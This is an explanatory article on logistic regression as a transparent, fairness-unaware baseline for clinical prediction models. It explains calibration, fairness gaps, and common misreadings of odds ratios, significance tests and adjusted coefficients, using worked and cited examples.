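# Logistic regression as a transparent, fairness-unaware baseline in clinical prediction

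## What a fairness-unaware logistic regression is and why it serves as the baseline

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of an event that either happens or does not, such as death within 30 days or admission to hospital. In medicine, it is a standard way to build a clinical prediction model, which turns a patient's characteristics (the predictors) into a probability of a diagnosis or outcome. Researchers who propose a more flexible model, or one meant to work equally well for different groups of patients, often fit an ordinary logistic regression to the same data as a baseline for judging the new model's accuracy or fairness. The baseline is "fairness-unaware" if they fit it to predict well, with no fairness goal.

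Diagnostic prediction models estimate whether a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later. Clinicians use both to decide whom to refer, test or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for such studies, lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures among the best-known models. Logistic regression is traditionally used for short-term outcomes, and Cox regression, a related method for the time until an event, for longer-term ones. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a random sample of publications that about 248,000 articles up to 2024 developed a prediction model, about 157,000 of them using some form of regression. Regression is less dominant among models in actual use: *Implementation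 and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) found 56 prognostic models that hospitals or clinics had put into service, of which 16 were random forests (averages of many decision trees) and 15 were logistic regressions.

### The formula

The model works with odds rather than probabilities. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. Logistic regression assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the predictors:

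log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a predictor, each β is the coefficient that says how much weight the predictor gets, and β₀, the intercept, is the log odds for a patient whose predictors are all zero. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ))

which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model for hospital admission has an intercept of −3, a coefficient of 0.3 per decade of age and a coefficient of 1.5 for an urgent triage category. A 60-year-old in the urgent category has log odds of −3 + 1.8 + 1.5 = 0.3, which is a probability of 57%. The same patient outside that category has log odds of −1.2 and a probability of 23%.

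Software estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the outcomes in the data most probable. This criterion has no term for differences between groups. Race or sex may still be included as a predictor, coded 0 or 1, which adds a constant to the log odds of everyone in the group coded 1.

### How researchers score accuracy and fairness

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so it does not measure whether the risks themselves are accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive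 AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the actual risks. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. ADNEX ranked tumours well, but among 894 women in a later study, there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

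Two further measures need a threshold, the risk at which clinicians act. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of those without it whom the model flags. At the usual ADNEX threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours (a sensitivity of 95%) and 164 of the 460 with benign ones (a false positive rate of 36%).

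All of these can differ between groups. In the following invented example, a model assigns each patient in two groups of 200 a risk of either 50% or 10%, and clinicians act on risks of 20% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk (number with the outcome) | 100 (50) | 20 (10) |
| Patients at 10% risk (number with the outcome) | 100 (10) | 180 (18) |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.65 |
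| Sensitivity | 50 of 60, or 83% | 10 of 28, or 36% |
| False positive rate | 50 of 140, or 36% | 10 of 172, or 6% |

Calibration is perfect in both groups, because exactly half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the outcome, as do exactly a tenth of those with a predicted risk of 10%. If 36 of group B's 180 low-risk patients had the outcome, their true risk would be 20%, and the model would understate it by half. The equal opportunity gap is the largest difference in sensitivity between groups, here 48 percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate. The false positive rates differ by 30 points, so it is also 48 points.

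Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced both criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as conditions of exact equality. *FAIM* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a study of admissions from emergency departments in Boston and Singapore, converts each condition into a gap by subtracting the lowest group rate from the highest, so the size of the gap depends only on the two most extreme groups. The study combines race with sex, which turns the five racial categories in the Boston data into ten subgroups.

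The meaning of a gap depends on its cause. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which sensitivity is 0.7 in one group and 0.4 in the other, while the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.3 on either definition, and the model both misses a larger share of true cases in the second group and raises false alarms there more often. In the table above, by contrast, every predicted risk is correct, and the gap arises because the outcome is rarer in group B and fewer of its cases can be recognized in advance. That model would satisfy a reader who cares about calibration but not one who cares about equal opportunity.

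The gaps also depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 5% in the example makes the model flag everybody, so both gaps drop to zero and the model is useless. A published gap therefore applies to a model at a particular threshold. Liu and colleagues choose theirs by Youden's index, which maximizes sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Van Calster and colleagues object to using this index in general because it gives sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) equal importance, and in medicine a missed case and a false alarm almost never matter equally. The 10% threshold for ADNEX, for instance, implies that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.

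### Two meanings of "unaware"

Liu and colleagues' fairness-unaware baseline includes race and sex as predictors. The name can be confused with the older term "fairness through unawareness", which means nearly the opposite. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions. The baseline does not meet that definition, but the model Liu and colleagues call "under blindness" does, because they drop the sensitive variables, race and sex, and refit the regression.

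Kusner and colleagues also state the standard objection that the remaining predictors can carry the same information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as an example. In the emergency department, Liu and colleagues suspect the patient's pain score, which may itself have a sex bias.

When a logistic regression contains an indicator for each racial group, maximum likelihood makes the average predicted risk in every group equal to the observed rate in the development data. Without the indicators, this equality is guaranteed only across all patients, and predicted risks can be too high for one group and too low for another. Dropping race can therefore narrow a gap in sensitivity between groups while worsening calibration within them.

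Studies differ in which version they use as the baseline. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, leaves 15 sensitive attributes out of every model it audits, including the logistic regression, while describing the removal of a protected attribute as "a well-known non-solution". Fairness theory also uses "unaware" in another sense. The "unaware" models in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) satisfy a fairness constraint but predict without access to the sensitive attribute. In clinical terms, these models are fairness-aware because they were built to reduce differences between groups.

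### Which logistic regression?

The term "logistic regression" is ambiguous. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a statistical version from a machine-learning version. In the statistical version, researchers choose the predictors and the shape of the model on clinical grounds before the analysis, and they do no data-driven tuning. The machine-learning version uses the same equation for p, but more of the model is determined from the data. An algorithm may pick the predictors from a longer list, and the fitting usually includes a penalty on large coefficients.

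Penalized logistic regression maximizes the log-likelihood minus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients (an L2 penalty) or of their absolute values (the LASSO). A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero, and the LASSO sets some of them to exactly zero, which removes those predictors. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, in which they fit the model repeatedly on part of the data and keep the value that predicts the remainder best. The penalty often improves prediction, but because it deliberately shrinks the coefficients, the textbook confidence intervals and significance tests do not apply to them unchanged.

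Hu and colleagues define a tuned LASSO model as machine learning, but *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, counts LASSO models as logistic regression and excludes studies that use machine learning. Two summaries of the same comparison of logistic regression with machine learning could therefore count the same result in favor of different methods. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that penalized regression does not find curved relationships or interactions on its own (an interaction is a case where the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another). In that respect, it is closer to ordinary logistic regression than to boosted trees.

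The fairness literature uses both versions as baselines. The baseline in *KAISEN* has an L2 penalty. Liu and colleagues describe theirs as conventionally trained and report its odds ratios and confidence intervals, the use for which the statistical version is best suited.

### The reasons authors give

Liu and colleagues say they chose logistic regression to match clinical studies that value transparency and "statistical functionality" as well as discrimination. They use "statistical functionality" to mean output such as odds ratios, which come from the coefficients and show how the odds of the outcome change with each predictor. They add that a yes-or-no prediction without an explanation may not be enough for clinical decisions. *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) also builds its fairness method on logistic regression for interpretability, and compares it with a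 "vanilla" logistic model without a fairness component.

*AI-Derived Reproductive Phenotypes and Explainable ML for Concurrent Early Multimorbidity* (Adetunji, 2026) justifies logistic regression by its calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match observed rates, as well as its readability. The study uses NHANES, a national health survey, to estimate which of 1,602 American women aged 20 to 44 had at least two of five chronic conditions; 106 did. The regression is fairness-unaware in the same sense as that of Liu and colleagues, since race and ethnicity are among the predictors and there is no fairness goal. Adetunji kept it beside a boosted-tree model as a "clinically transparent, consistently well-calibrated reference model" that remains competitive in rigorous comparisons.

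Researchers also choose logistic regression because it is familiar. *Development and Validation of Daping Orthopedics Operative Risk Scoring System*, which presents a score for older patients with hip fractures, justifies the choice partly by precedent. The earlier POSSUM family of surgical risk scores used logistic regression, so a new score built the same way is easier to compare with them and easier for clinicians to accept. Hu and colleagues observe that machine-learning studies typically use logistic regression as their reference model, and each study that does so gives later studies more reason to do the same.

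Logistic regression also needs less data than flexible learners, which find curves and interactions by themselves. This matters because clinical datasets are often small and noisy, with few predictors, and a flexible learner needs more patients before its predictions become stable. Hu and colleagues describe testing stability by developing the model again on another sample of the same size and checking whether the same patient gets a similar risk. They cite a finding that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per candidate predictor as statistical logistic regression. Even so, 73% of the logistic models in a 2023 review had fewer patients than the recommended minimum. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model*, which concerns blood clots after neurosurgery for brain injury, uses logistic regression partly because the dataset had only 205 events.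 The other reasons were that its AUC was almost the same as that of the best boosted trees and that clinicians can inspect and correct its probabilities directly.

The last reason is that an author can print a logistic regression in one line, and anyone with a calculator can recompute a patient's risk or test the formula at another hospital. The model also converts readily into a nomogram, a printed chart on which a clinician adds up points. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* lists this as an advantage, along with interpretable coefficients and reliable performance in moderate samples. Collins and colleagues ask authors to supply the full model, as a formula, code or software, so that others can evaluate it, and they note that flexible methods typically do not yield a simple equation. However, only 37 of the 109 regression articles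 that Arshi and colleagues examined presented the final model.

### How a careless baseline flatters its rival

These reasons all apply to logistic regression done with some care. Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Baseline Models*, warn that researchers often compare a new method with a weak baseline, such as a regression with only one straight-line term per predictor. The sum in the formula has to be linear in the coefficients, but a researcher can enter age squared, or the product of age and sex, as an additional x. If very low and very high body temperature both raise the risk of death, a single straight-line term for temperature may get a coefficient near zero. Any method that can fit curves will then predict better, though using two temperature terms in the regression would have closed much of the gap.

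They define a strong baseline as one that a practitioner can interpret directly and that the researcher has tuned for the task, with nonlinear terms and interactions where the data support them, and scored with suitable measures, including one related to clinical usefulness. In Hu and colleagues' terms, this advice moves the baseline some way from the statistical version towards the machine-learning one. In one of their re-analyses, on deaths among about 29,000 people with COVID-19, a published neural network had an AUC of about 0.7, while a logistic regression they fitted more carefully reached about 0.83.

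Part of that care was to weight the rare deaths more heavily, which inflates the predicted risks. Only 1.83% of the patients died, so weights that balance the two outcomes count each death about 54 times as much as each survival. This raises the predicted odds by roughly the same factor, so a patient with a true risk of 1.83% gets a predicted risk near 50%. Such a model may rank patients well, but it is not the well-calibrated reference that Adetunji had in mind unless it is recalibrated. Collins and colleagues ask authors to report that step.

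When models are compared on fairness, the choice of predictors matters as much as the form in which they enter the model. If the baseline includes race and a fairness method's final model does not, any gain from simply removing race is attributed to the method. Liu and colleagues guard against this by reporting the blind regression, which omits race, alongside the baseline.

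## How odds ratios and significance tests are read, and where the reading fails

Liu and colleagues, like many clinical researchers, value logistic regression for its coefficient table, which lists each predictor's weight and a measure of how precisely it was estimated. A clinician can read this table without knowing how the software produced it, but several common misreadings come from the way the numbers are calculated.

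### How software finds the coefficients

Let yᵢ be 1 if patient i had the outcome and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the patient's predicted risk. The likelihood is the product, over all patients, of pᵢ for those who had the outcome and 1 − pᵢ for those who did not. A patient who died contributes 0.8 to the product if the predicted risk was 80%, and only 0.1 if it was 10%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and substituting the logistic formula gives

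ℓ(β) = Σ [ yᵢ(β·xᵢ) − log(1 + e^(β·xᵢ)) ]

where β·xᵢ is the patient's weighted sum of predictors, including the intercept. At the maximum, the slope of this function is zero with respect to every coefficient, which gives one equation for each predictor j:

Σ xᵢⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

For a predictor coded 0 or 1, the equation requires the predicted risks in the group coded 1 to add up to the number of outcomes in that group. In a regression with an indicator for each racial group, the average predicted risk therefore matches the observed outcome rate in every group of the development data.

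The equations have no algebraic solution, so software approaches the maximum of ℓ in steps, using the slope and curvature of ℓ to choose each one. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* gives an example with 500 simulated observations in which five steps are enough. The true coefficients are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.2, and the estimates are 0.64, 0.17 and −0.19. The differences are sampling error, and the standard error is an estimate of their typical size.

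Standard errors also come from the curvature. If ℓ falls away steeply on both sides of its peak, only a narrow range of coefficients fits the data almost as well as the best ones. The Fisher information measures this steepness. In logistic regression it is the matrix XᵀWX, where X has one row of predictors per patient and W has the values pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal. Software inverts the matrix, and the square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors. A patient with a risk of 50% adds 0.25 to W and a patient with a risk of 2% adds about 0.02, so data on rare outcomes carry much less information per patient. For a simple comparison of two groups, the formula reduces to

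SE² = 1 / (n₀p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1 / (n₁p₁(1 − p₁))

With 1,000 patients at a risk of 18.2% and 1,000 at 42.6%, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.10. Having four times as many patients in each group would halve it.

In large samples, the estimates are roughly normally distributed around the true coefficients. The Wald test therefore divides a coefficient by its standard error and compares the result, z, with a standard normal distribution. The P-value is the probability of a z at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. It is below 0.05 when z is more than 1.96 from zero in either direction. The 95% confidence interval is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated the study many times and the form of the model was right, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true coefficient.

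This approximation can fail badly in small groups. Suppose a dataset has 15 patients in one racial category and none of them dies. The likelihood keeps rising as the coefficient for that category falls, so the software stops at some large negative value with an enormous standard error, and the Wald P-value is close to 1. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the term, handles this case better. If there are many other patients and their risk is 20%, it gives a P-value of about 0.01.

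### A worked coefficient table

The numbers below are invented, for a model of hospital admission from the emergency department.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | 0.08 | |
| High-risk triage | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3.32 (2.73 to 4.04) |
| Age, per decade above 50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.28 (1.21 to 1.36) |

A 70-year-old outside the high-risk category has log odds of −2.0 + 2 × 0.25 = −1.5, so the odds are e^−1.5 = 0.223 and the risk is 18.2%. High-risk triage adds 1.2 to the log odds, making them −0.3, which raises the odds to 0.741 and the risk to 42.6%. The odds ratio is 0.741 / 0.223 = e^1.2 = 3.32. Its 95% confidence interval runs from e^(1.2 − 0.196) to e^(1.2 + 0.196), or 2.73 to 4.04, and z is 12.

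The risk ratio, the factor by which the probability rises, is only 2.33. It also depends on the patient. High-risk triage raises the risk of a 50-year-old from 11.9% to 31.0%, a risk ratio of 2.60, and that of a 90-year-old from 26.9% to 55.0%, a risk ratio of 2.04. The odds ratio is 3.32 at every age because the person who wrote the model's formula assumed no interaction between age and triage, and the data may not support that assumption.

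The signs of the coefficients in this table are the easiest thing for a clinician to check. Older patients and those in the high-risk category should need admission more often, and both coefficients are positive. The sizes are harder to judge because they depend on the units. High-risk triage has the same weight as 48 years of age (1.2 / 0.25 = 4.8 decades), which an emergency physician might find too much or too little. If age were in years instead of decades, its odds ratio would be about 1.03, which looks negligible, but the predictions would be identical. *Logistic Regression* gives a real example, a model of diabetes among Pima women, a Native American group with very high rates of the disease. The odds ratio for diastolic blood pressure is 1.04 per millimetre of mercury, so a difference of 20 millimetres multiplies the odds by 2.2.

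The confidence interval shows how precise an odds ratio is. In the Pima model, women who had ever been pregnant had an odds ratio for diabetes of 0.63, with a P-value of 0.27. The interval, calculated from the standard error, is 0.27 to 1.45, so the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 73% lower to 45% higher than those of women who had never been pregnant. A reader who saw only "not significant" might wrongly conclude that pregnancy makes no difference.

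Clinicians can also notice that a predictor is missing, such as oxygen saturation in the invented model, but only if they know it matters. A term for race or sex is easy to find if the model includes one. Suppose the developers had added an indicator for women with a coefficient of −0.4. A 70-year-old woman in the high-risk category would then have a predicted risk of 33%, compared with 43% for a man of the same age and category. Her risk would equal that of a 54-year-old man in that category. A clinician could then ask whether women really need admission less often or whether hospitals have been slower to admit them. The table shows how much the term changes the predicted risk, but a clinician could not tell from it which explanation is right.

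### Odds ratios read as risk ratios

Few people think in odds, so readers often take an odds ratio of 0.6 to mean "40% less likely". That is nearly right only when the outcome is rare. An odds ratio of 3.32 corresponds to a risk ratio of 3.24 at a baseline risk of 1%, but to 1.39 at a baseline risk of 60%. Cummings states in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios* that the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio when the outcome is common.

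The best-known case of this mistake concerns race and sex. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 primary care physicians a recorded interview with a patient who had chest pain. Eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and two ages, played the patients, reading the same scripts in identical gowns. The researchers also varied the type of pain, coronary risk and stress test result, which made 144 possible cases in all. They assigned the cases to physicians at random, and each physician decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart.

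Physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women and, by coincidence, the same percentages of white and black patients, respectively. A logistic regression that adjusted for the other factors gave an odds ratio of 0.6 (0.4 to 0.9) both for women compared with men and for black patients compared with white patients. The abstract reported these odds ratios. The risk ratio is 84.7 / 90.6, or 0.93, so women and black patients were about 7% less likely to be referred.

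The trade article *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) reported that black patients received 60% of the referrals that white patients did, and that black women received "just 40% of the referrals of white men". According to California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated*, the White House held meetings after such coverage and there was talk of congressional hearings. In July 1999 three physicians, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, published a critique in the journal that had published the study. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they put most of the blame on the study and the journal's editors, since the media had largely repeated what researchers told them. The study's authors and the editors agreed that the odds ratios had been confusing.

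Schwartz and her coauthors had a second objection, which matters more for interpreting a race coefficient. The regression reported in the abstract had one term for race and one for sex, but no interaction between them. When Schulman and colleagues added the interaction, the results for black women accounted for the entire difference.

| Patient | Referral rate | Odds ratio against white men | Risk ratio |
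|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 91% | 1 | 1 |
| Black man | 91% | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.1) | 1.0 |
| White woman | 91% | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.1) | 1.0 |
| Black woman | 79% | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.7) | 0.87 |

Dartmouth Medical School gives the referral rate for black women as 78%. The published averages imply 78.8%, because the four groups were of equal size and the average for women was 84.7%. Either way, the model without the interaction gave black men and white women a disadvantage that neither group had in the data. Black women did have a disadvantage, and it was not trivial. Physicians declined to refer 21% of them, against 9% of the other patients, so the risk ratio for going without a referral is above 2. The size of the disparity as a risk ratio depends on whether one counts the patients who were referred or those who were not, so the plain percentages are the safest thing to report.

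Odds ratios do not have this problem. As Cummings notes, the odds ratio for being referred is the inverse of the odds ratio for not being referred. Odds ratios also have an advantage in case-control studies, where researchers recruit people with a disease and a separate sample of people without it. If researchers fitted the admission model to all admitted patients but only a tenth of those sent home, the odds in every group would rise tenfold and the odds ratio for triage would still be 3.32. But the predicted risk for the 70-year-old outside the high-risk category would be 69% instead of 18%, because the intercept would be too high. Checking a model's odds ratios therefore may not reveal that its predicted risks are far off.

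### Odds ratios that move without confounding

Non-collapsibility complicates the reading of odds ratios even for someone who never confuses odds with risks. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in severely ill patients and from 50% to 80% in mildly ill ones. The odds go from 0.25 to 1 in the first group and from 1 to 4 in the second, so the odds ratio is 4 in both. If the groups are equally large and half of each gets the treatment, recovery in the whole population rises from 35% to 65%. The odds then go from 0.538 to 1.857, so the odds ratio for the whole population is 3.45.

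The discrepancy arises because pooling the groups averages their probabilities, and the odds ratio is a nonlinear function of those probabilities. Confounding is not the cause, since severity is unrelated to treatment. The risk difference is 30 percentage points in both groups and overall. The risk ratios are 2.5 and 1.6 in the two groups and 1.86 overall, which lies between them, as expected of an average.

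The effect can be much larger. *Making apples from oranges* describes a hypothetical randomized trial in which treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, and a patient characteristic, spread evenly from −10 to 10, adds its value to the log odds. Averaged over that characteristic, treatment raises the risk from 50% to 61.5%, an odds ratio of only 1.6. Both odds ratios are correct, but 10 applies to patients who share the same value of the characteristic, and 1.6 applies to the whole population.

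In most clinical examples, the gap between the odds ratio within groups and the pooled odds ratio is smaller. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains that a large gap requires both an odds ratio far from 1 within the groups and large differences in risk between them, and that pooling can pull the ratio towards 1 but never past it. In its example, pooling two age groups of roughly equal size lowers the odds ratio from 1.54 within each group to 1.23. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, shows that the odds ratio from a case-control study is collapsible if researchers draw the controls from everyone at risk at the start, because it then estimates a risk ratio.

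Researchers often add a predictor to a regression and treat the change in another coefficient as a measure of confounding. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* examines this practice. Part of the change may be due to non-collapsibility. Dropping race and refitting the model raises the same problem. If race predicts the outcome, the odds ratios of the other predictors can shift even if none of them is related to race, though usually not by much. It is better to compare the two models' predicted risks, patient by patient or averaged over each group.

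Non-collapsibility also affects the Wald test. In a randomized trial analysed by linear regression, adjusting for a good predictor makes the estimate of the treatment effect more precise. In logistic regression, the same adjustment increases the standard error, which researchers used to take as a reason not to adjust. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that the adjusted and unadjusted models estimate different quantities. The adjusted coefficient is generally larger, so the test can gain power even as the standard error grows. If the treatment has no effect, both odds ratios are 1, so non-collapsibility does not distort the test of that hypothesis.

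### Coefficients read as causes

Coefficient tables are usually captioned "adjusted odds ratios", which can lead readers to take each row as the effect of one factor with everything else held equal. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named this mistake after the table where medical papers usually report such results. Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. Age affects smoking, and both affect the risk of HIV infection and the risk of stroke.

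If those are the only causal links, the HIV coefficient represents the total effect of infection on the log odds of stroke, because the model adjusts for everything that influences both. The smoking and age coefficients look the same in the table but represent only part of each variable's effect. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, since the model holds infection fixed. The age coefficient leaves out the effects of age that run through smoking or HIV.

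The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still sound, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only path from that factor to HIV. But the smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of the unmeasured factor. The age coefficient is also biased. Age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking, so they become correlated among people who smoke the same amount, even if they are unrelated in the population. The age coefficient then includes part of the factor's effect. A regression can therefore give a valid estimate for the exposure it was built to study and biased estimates for every other variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustments to all its variables, but different variables need different ones.

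Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *OpenSAFELY*, which used the records of 17 million adults in England, 10,926 of whom had died of COVID-19. They used Cox regression, which gives hazard ratios, but the same problem applies to odds ratios. Current smokers had a higher risk of death than people who had never smoked in a model adjusted only for age and sex. After full adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97), which makes smoking look protective. Chronic respiratory disease accounted for most of the change, as the ratio was 0.98 when the model adjusted only for age, sex and that condition. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so holding the disease fixed removes part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The ratio was 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18) when the model adjusted only for demographic factors.

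Williamson and colleagues warned against reading the adjusted figure causally. According to *Lost without a cause*, an article on causal reasoning in health research, some readers still read it that way, and policies followed. The same article accepts putting all the predictors in one model if the model is used only for prediction. *Common pitfalls in critical care research* makes a similar exception for some prognostic research.

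That exception protects the predictions of a clinical model, but it weakens the case for reading its coefficients. A clinician who removes smoking from the model because an odds ratio of 0.89 looks absurd may make the predictions worse, since the coefficient may be right for patients with the same recorded lung disease. But accepting the number may lead the clinician to conclude that patients need not quit. In the best-known example, a model of pneumonia deaths made asthma appear protective because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively. Tennant (2020) takes the strictest position in *Table 2 Fallacy*, listing the coefficients of predictive models as uninterpretable. On this view, transparency lets a reader see a coefficient, but interpreting it requires a causal model of how the data arose. This goes too far if it implies that reading coefficients is pointless, because a surprising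 sign is a good reason to ask how the data arose, even though the table alone cannot provide the answer.

Race coefficients need the same care. In *OpenSAFELY*, people in black, South Asian and mixed ethnic groups had hazard ratios of 1.62 to 1.88 against white people after adjustment for age and sex. Further adjustment for deprivation and medical conditions lowered the range for non-white groups to 1.43 to 1.48. Deaths were so rare that non-collapsibility can hardly account for this change. The smaller figures are useful for testing whether deprivation and medical conditions explain the disparity, and Williamson and colleagues conclude that these factors explain only a small part of it. But the smaller figures don't measure the full disparity, because they leave out any harm that reaches patients through deprivation or earlier illness.

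### Predictors that trade weight

Smoking and lung disease also carry overlapping information, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret even when no causal question is involved. When two predictors overlap, the data determine their combined weight much better than the weight of either. Suppose two blood tests for inflammation are almost identical on a standardized scale. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, of 1.0 and 0, or of 1.3 and −0.3 would all give nearly the same predictions. Which pair appears in the table depends on chance variation in the sample, yet a clinician would criticize each pair differently.

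Large standard errors can be a sign that predictors are correlated. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 2.3 times what they would be without the correlation. With 250 patients and an average risk around 20%, two coefficients of 0.5 would each have a standard error of roughly 0.4, and neither would be significant. Their sum of 1.0 would have a standard error below 0.2 and be highly significant. A researcher who dropped both predictors because neither was significant would lose the strong predictive information they carry together.

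An L2 penalty tends to divide the weight evenly between two similar predictors, while the LASSO tends to keep one and set the other's coefficient to zero. Which one it keeps may change in a new sample, so a zero coefficient does not show that the dropped predictor is unrelated to the outcome.

By the same mechanism, other predictors can stand in for race after developers drop it. The coefficient of a correlated predictor, such as insurance status, takes on some of the weight that race had. A reader can see this only by comparing the coefficient tables with and without race or, better, by comparing the predicted risks in each group. Shifting weight between correlated predictors does little harm to predictions as long as the correlation holds, but it can do great harm at another hospital where it does not, for example because one of the two blood tests comes from a different laboratory.

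### What significance does not measure

*Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* analysed 385,867 abstracts and found that confidence intervals were still markedly less common than P-values. A P-value combines the size of an association and its uncertainty into one number, whereas a confidence interval shows them separately.

A predictor with a coefficient of 0.05 has an odds ratio of 1.05. If its standard error is 0.10, z is 0.5 and the P-value is 0.62. With a hundred times as many patients and the same coefficient, the standard error is 0.01, z is 5 and the P-value is below one in a million, but the predictor is no more useful. If half the patients have the characteristic, its AUC by itself is about 0.506, barely better than guessing. Hospital databases now often hold hundreds of thousands of admissions, so nearly every coefficient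 in a baseline fitted to them may be significant. A small P-value also doesn't justify reading an odds ratio as causal. In *OpenSAFELY*, the interval for smoking excluded 1, but the apparent protection came largely from the adjustment.

In small datasets, a significance test can miss a real difference. In the study of cardiac referrals, the interaction between race and sex had a P-value of 0.06. A researcher who kept only terms below 0.05 would have dropped it and reported that physicians disadvantaged all women and all black patients, although the data showed a difference only for black women. Tests for interactions need far more patients than tests for single predictors, so a non-significant interaction between race and another variable is weak evidence that one set of coefficients fits all patients.

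P-values lose their stated meaning when researchers use the same data to choose which predictors stay in the model. Many researchers test a long list of candidates and keep those with P-values below 0.05. With 20 independent candidates that have no relation to the outcome, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Researchers then report that predictor's P-value as if they had planned to study it from the start.

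Selecting predictors by significance also exaggerates the coefficients of those that do matter. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.15 and the standard error is 0.10. The estimate has to exceed 0.196 to be significant, which happens in about a third of samples, and in those samples it averages 0.26. The published odds ratio would typically be about 1.30 when the true one is 1.16. The published interval is also misleading because it is calculated without accounting for the selection. Choosing a model for its fairness from many candidates causes the same problem.

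Penalization also invalidates the test, because the usual standard error does not account for the deliberate shrinkage of the coefficients or for the use of the same data to choose λ by cross-validation. The test also assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, which fails with the LASSO because it sets many of them to exactly zero. Methods for inference after selection exist, but ordinary software output does not apply them. A researcher who wants both a penalized model and significance tests can also fit an unpenalized regression with the same prespecified predictors and report the two separately.

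Researchers assessing a predictor in a prediction model usually need to know how much accuracy the model loses without it. They can measure this by refitting the model without the predictor and comparing AUC, calibration and the number of patients who cross the treatment threshold, preferably in patients whose data were not used for fitting.

### When a linear model stops being readable

The problems so far affect small and large models alike. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency, including two that a linear model can fail to meet. One is that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which isn't possible with hundreds of predictors. Another is that each input and coefficient has an intuitive meaning by itself, which isn't the case when the inputs are heavily processed. Someone who could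 follow a coefficient for heart rate may be unable to interpret one for the standardized logarithm of heart-rate variability over six hours, multiplied by an indicator for a missing blood test.

Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work from rawer data. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are always easier to interpret. He also warns that weights are fragile even when the inputs are plain. For example, the association between vaccination and influenza risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, which make people more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill.

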